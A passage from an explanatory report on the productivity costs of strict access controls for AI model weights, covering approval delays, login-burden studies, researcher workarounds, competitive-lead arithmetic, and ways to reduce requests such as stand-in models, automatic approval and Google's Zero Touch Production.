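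The figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on the cost of the next-cheapest route. At a laboratory where 100 researchers can copy the weights from the laptops on which they read email, that route may cost less than compromising the directory would without tiers. Adding tiers for the directory's administrators would then add almost nothing to the cost of the theft.

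## The cost in researchers' time, and ways to reduce it

If researchers can copy a model's weights from the laptops they use for email, a laboratory has to restrict researchers as well as administrators. These restrictions take up working time, and people who lose too much time find ways to bypass them.

### Six separate costs

| Cost | What happens | How a laboratory could measure it |
|---|---|---|
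| Waiting for approval | A researcher can't open a checkpoint until a colleague answers | Time from request to grant in the access log |
| Interrupting approvers | The colleague stops work to read the request | Requests per approver, and how long each takes to get back to work |
| Switching devices | A researcher moves between a PAW and an ordinary laptop | Logins per day on each device |
| Losing tools | Software that reads the full weights stops working | Hours that engineers spend on replacements |
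| Slower repairs | An engineer waits for a second person while a service is down | Extra minutes per outage |
| Research not attempted | Someone drops an idea because getting access seems too much trouble | Surveys, and the number of small experiments before and after the change |

A fixed delay does the most harm to short experiments. A six-minute wait adds 1.25% to an eight-hour experiment but 60% to a ten-minute one. Researchers use quick checks to decide which long experiments to run, so losing those checks could waste computing time as well.

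From SL3 upwards, RAND's rules exclude popular debugging and interpretability software, so a laboratory has to rewrite the software around a restricted interface or move the work to an isolated network. Even an environment that runs any code can be awkward to use. One of RAND's examples is a server that returns only 400 kilobytes an hour, enough for a few simple graphs or one detailed image. RAND expects that laboratories may have to develop ways to express results in less data and to stop researchers from accidentally using up a monthly allowance.

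Security rules hinder repairs most at SL5, RAND's highest security level. RAND's list for that level puts security so far above availability that staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in a live service.

### A sum for 200 researchers

Suppose 200 researchers each make five access requests a day and lose six minutes on each:

200 × 5 × 6 = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours a day

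Each researcher loses 30 minutes, or 6.25% of an eight-hour day. If a colleague spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 requests, approvers lose another 33 hours, or about four working days.

If a researcher makes r requests a day and loses m minutes on each, the requests take up r × m / 480 of an eight-hour day. Cutting the group from 200 researchers to 50 would reduce the laboratory's total loss by three quarters, but each remaining researcher would lose as much time as before.

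Doubling either r or m doubles the loss, but m is much harder to estimate. It has several parts:

m = a + f × w + s

Here a is the time to write the request, w is the wait, f is the share of the wait in which the researcher gets nothing else done, and s is the time to resume work. Six minutes could consist of one minute of writing, three minutes lost from a 30-minute wait (f = 0.1), and two minutes to resume work. The table changes one assumption at a time.

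| Change | Minutes lost per request | Researchers' hours per day | Share of their day | Approvers' hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | 6.25% | 33 |
| One request a day instead of five | 6 | 20 | 1.25% | 7 |
| A two-hour wait | 15 | 250 | 15.6% | 33 |
| Researchers idle for half the wait | 18 | 300 | 18.75% | 33 |
| Approvers need five more minutes to get back to work | 6 | 100 | 6.25% | 117 |
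| Immediate automatic approval | 1 | 17 | 1% | 0 |

The time lost depends most on whether researchers can do other work while they wait for access. A researcher running several experiments may lose almost nothing, but one in the middle of debugging may lose the full half hour. This difference matters little if the laboratory answers requests within a minute.

Approvers could lose more time to interruptions than researchers lose by waiting. Approvers could answer requests once an hour to protect their concentration, but the average wait would then be at least half an hour. If each researcher's AI agents made another 50 requests a day that needed a person's approval, approvers would lose a further 333 hours a day, equivalent to about 42 full-time staff.

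### What studies of security at work found

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the personal benefits and drawbacks of complying, including drawbacks they only expected. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides summarizing the paper's idea, perceived effort matters more than measured effort and builds up over successive tasks. Each employee therefore has a limited willingness to comply, called the compliance budget, and every security task uses up some of it.

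Infosecurity Magazine adds that the point at which people stop complying depends on the company's culture, how visible its monitoring is, and how consistently it applies sanctions. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often people break rules, though they can suggest why.

If researchers have limited patience for security controls, a laboratory can't judge each control separately. An approval step for an unimportant test server would use up patience that researchers need for the step that protects the weights. Dropping the test server's step could make the one for the weights work better.

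The best measurements come from NIST, the US government's standards institute. In *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked NIST employees to write down every login over 24 hours and then interviewed them. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014) analysed the same diaries in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*. Of the 23 people who returned their diaries on time, 16 were researchers, so the sample is fairly relevant to an AI laboratory. The whole group recorded 528 logins, an average of 23 each, and about 9% of the logins went wrong.

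Steves and colleagues estimated that a manual login takes about 14 seconds and one with a password manager about 5, using a standard model of how long people take to type and click. Sasse and colleagues give 10 and 4 seconds. At 14 seconds each, 23 logins take just over five minutes, or about 1% of an eight-hour day. The interruption may waste more time than the typing. Sasse and colleagues cite research that switching tasks can affect concentration for 20 to 30 minutes. If each login took away only one extra minute of useful work, the loss would be 23 minutes, almost 5% of the day.

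The participants valued their organization's security, but in the interviews they also described problems that a count of logins would not show. Some saved up small tasks to do with one login, which delayed the work. Others refused a work laptop because its encrypted disk needed an extra login, so when they travelled, colleagues waited days for replies. One had stopped developing software with people at other institutions because moving it between organizations was too hard. Some didn't pursue new ideas because they expected a "battle with security".

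One participant's login card also opened doors, and the participant kept leaving it in the computer and getting locked out of the building. A laboratory that uses the same card for privileged access workstations and doors could have this problem whenever a researcher leaves a guarded room.

The NIST study had no comparison group with fewer logins, and its participants volunteered, so they may have been unusually annoyed by logging in. Most of the logins used passwords, and a hardware key might be quicker. But *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life* (2016), another diary study, found that systems wrongly rejected 3% to 12% of attempts across many types of authentication. At those rates, someone who made five requests a day would face a false rejection every two to seven working days.

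These studies show that small security tasks can change how people work. None of them measured how long people take to request privileged access or open model weights, so they can't confirm the six-minute figure in the calculation.

### Workarounds that undo the control

*Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that they failed to follow security policies because they thought the policies conflicted with productive work. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse drew on 118 interviews at a large multinational company. They found that some employees replace a rule they find unworkable with their own version, rather than simply obeying or ignoring it, and called this "shadow security". These employees still want to protect the company, but they may not know which attack the official rule addresses.

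A researcher might get approval to use a checkpoint, leave the session open on a server and let three colleagues use it. Four people then have access on one approval, and the log records everything they do under the first researcher's name. An intruder on any of their four laptops can also use the session.

Some NIST participants kept moving the mouse so that their computers wouldn't lock. A researcher could similarly write a script that requests access again whenever it expires. In the earlier just-in-time example, the privilege would then be active for all 168 hours of the week instead of 8, making it a standing privilege again.

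Saving up tasks can also weaken security. Someone who expects a long wait has a reason to request the widest role for the longest period, in case they need it later. Slow approval can therefore lengthen the access windows that just-in-time access is meant to shorten. People may also start using an emergency override for routine work, as staff did at the hospital that Røstad and Edsberg studied.

Unofficial copies are the most dangerous workaround for model weights. *Designing for the Human Element in Security* lists copying and emailing restricted documents among the things employees do, and RAND acknowledges that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to use them. The copy is then outside the approval system. If each of 200 researchers has a 1% chance of making such a copy in a year, the chance of at least one copy is:

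1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Telling researchers not to make copies is not enough. At SL2, RAND lets a laboratory either block improper copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the laboratory has to keep the weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't make another copy.

A laboratory that finds a workaround has to close it and find out why people needed it. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend studying workarounds as a basis for better security. Investigating a shared session may show that approvals take two hours on Friday afternoons, which the laboratory can fix. If it only punishes the researcher, others will probably hide their shared sessions more carefully.

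### Does strict access cost a laboratory its lead?

Critics of strict access controls argue that they slow research and let less careful rivals catch up. The controls may slow safety research in particular, because interpretability researchers need unusually flexible access to a model. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some also thought limits on output would stop theft without hindering legitimate work, while others thought they would do the opposite.

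In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, thought companies should pay for it even though he expected this to put them at a disadvantage against those that didn't. His estimate covers all security spending, so it is a poor guide to the cost of access controls alone.

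The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires any large transfer between weight enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which could slow researchers far more than waiting for approvals. They admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As one option, they mention letting each site train separately for a day and then carrying the updates between sites.

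Supporters of strict access reply that most work with a model doesn't require reading the raw weights, and RAND agrees. If only 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers have to make requests, losing 6.25% of their time reduces the laboratory's total research time by 1.25%. The loss could matter more if the other researchers depend on those 200.

Supporters also argue that a theft would cost the laboratory its lead anyway. Suppose the laboratory is L months ahead, strict access slows its research by a share s, and the controls reduce the yearly chance of theft by d. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the controls protect more of the lead than they cost when:

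d × L > 12 × s

With a six-month lead, controls that slow research by 1.25% have to reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than 2.5 percentage points to justify the delay. If all research slows by 6.25%, they have to reduce it by more than 12.5 points. Protecting the lead is therefore a good argument for controls that cause little delay, but a much weaker one for controls that cause a lot. The calculation also slightly overstates the case for strict access, because a thief gets the current model but not necessarily the research that will produce the next one.

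Theft of a model could harm the public as well as erode the laboratory's lead, and harm to the public is the better reason for burdensome controls. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and he expects that anyone willing to steal a more powerful model would also be less careful with it. If rivals had to adopt the same controls, the objection that they put a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage would mostly disappear, though the controls would still slow safety research.

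### Fewer requests and quicker answers

Thiergart and colleagues want to preserve "speed of innovation" by letting researchers prototype outside the enclaves. Suppose a program needs ten versions before it works, and testing and signing each version takes a day. A researcher who develops it inside an enclave would wait ten days, while one who develops it outside and brings in only the final version would wait one. If that version fails twice inside the enclave, the wait is still only three days.

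Researchers can use any tools they like on a small stand-in model whose theft would do little harm, or on one whose weights are already public. They can find most ordinary programming errors this way. They will probably miss behaviour that appears only in the largest models and faults caused by spreading a model over thousands of chips, so some work still needs the real weights. If stand-ins replaced four of the five daily requests in the sum, researchers would lose 1.25% of their time instead of 6.25%.

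Pre-approving tasks that researchers repeat saves them time. A laboratory can review a program once, such as one that runs a fixed set of tests on a new checkpoint, and let researchers run it without asking again. The approval has to cover an exact version of the program, or someone could change the program after the review. An intruder on a researcher's laptop could also run it, so the laboratory should pre-approve only tasks that would do no harm if an intruder ran them.

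Automatic approval covers a wider range of requests. If software approves 800 of the 1,000 daily requests immediately and people handle the other 200, researchers lose 33 hours a day and approvers about 7, so the total falls from 133 hours to 40. With fewer requests to read, approvers can also check each one more carefully.

The software has to rate each request by what the action could do rather than by who makes it, because an intruder may be using a trusted person's account. It can treat reading a training run's error rate as low-risk, but not exporting a large file. An intruder could still split an export into many small requests, so the software also needs a limit on total exports, like the one for activations. Anyone who can edit the software's rules belongs in Tier 0.

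A reviewed interface removes the need for many requests, because researchers can use it all day without being able to copy the weights. Such interfaces take a lot of engineering time to build, but a large laboratory could probably recover that time fairly quickly. Four engineers working on one for a year, at 1,800 hours each, would spend 7,200 hours. An interface that saved researchers half of their 100 hours a day would save that much time in 144 working days. This calculation leaves out maintenance and the review of new functions, which could take considerable time because researchers keep inventing methods.

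### Zero Touch Production

Google has applied similar ideas to the systems that run its services. Its book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a project called Zero Touch Production, under which every change to a live system must be made by automation, checked first by software, or made through an emergency route that leaves a record for auditors. One of the project's tools is a proxy, a program that checks an engineer's command against a policy, requests a second person's approval if the policy requires it, then records the command and runs it.

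Google estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Although Google was assessing its own systems, the estimate shows a benefit that the sum leaves out. Checks that stop intruders can also keep engineers from shutting down the wrong machines by mistake.

The benefit may still be small compared with the time researchers lose. If a laboratory has 100 outages a year and each takes 40 hours of engineers' time, preventing 13 of them saves 520 hours. The researchers in the earlier calculation lose that much in just over five days. A laboratory would save more time if engineers no longer had to request access for routine changes.

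Zero Touch Production suits the engineers who run a training cluster, because they restart jobs and replace failed machines in much the same way each time. The software has much less to check against when a researcher writes a new experiment every day, so a stand-in model or a reviewed interface would probably save more time for that work.
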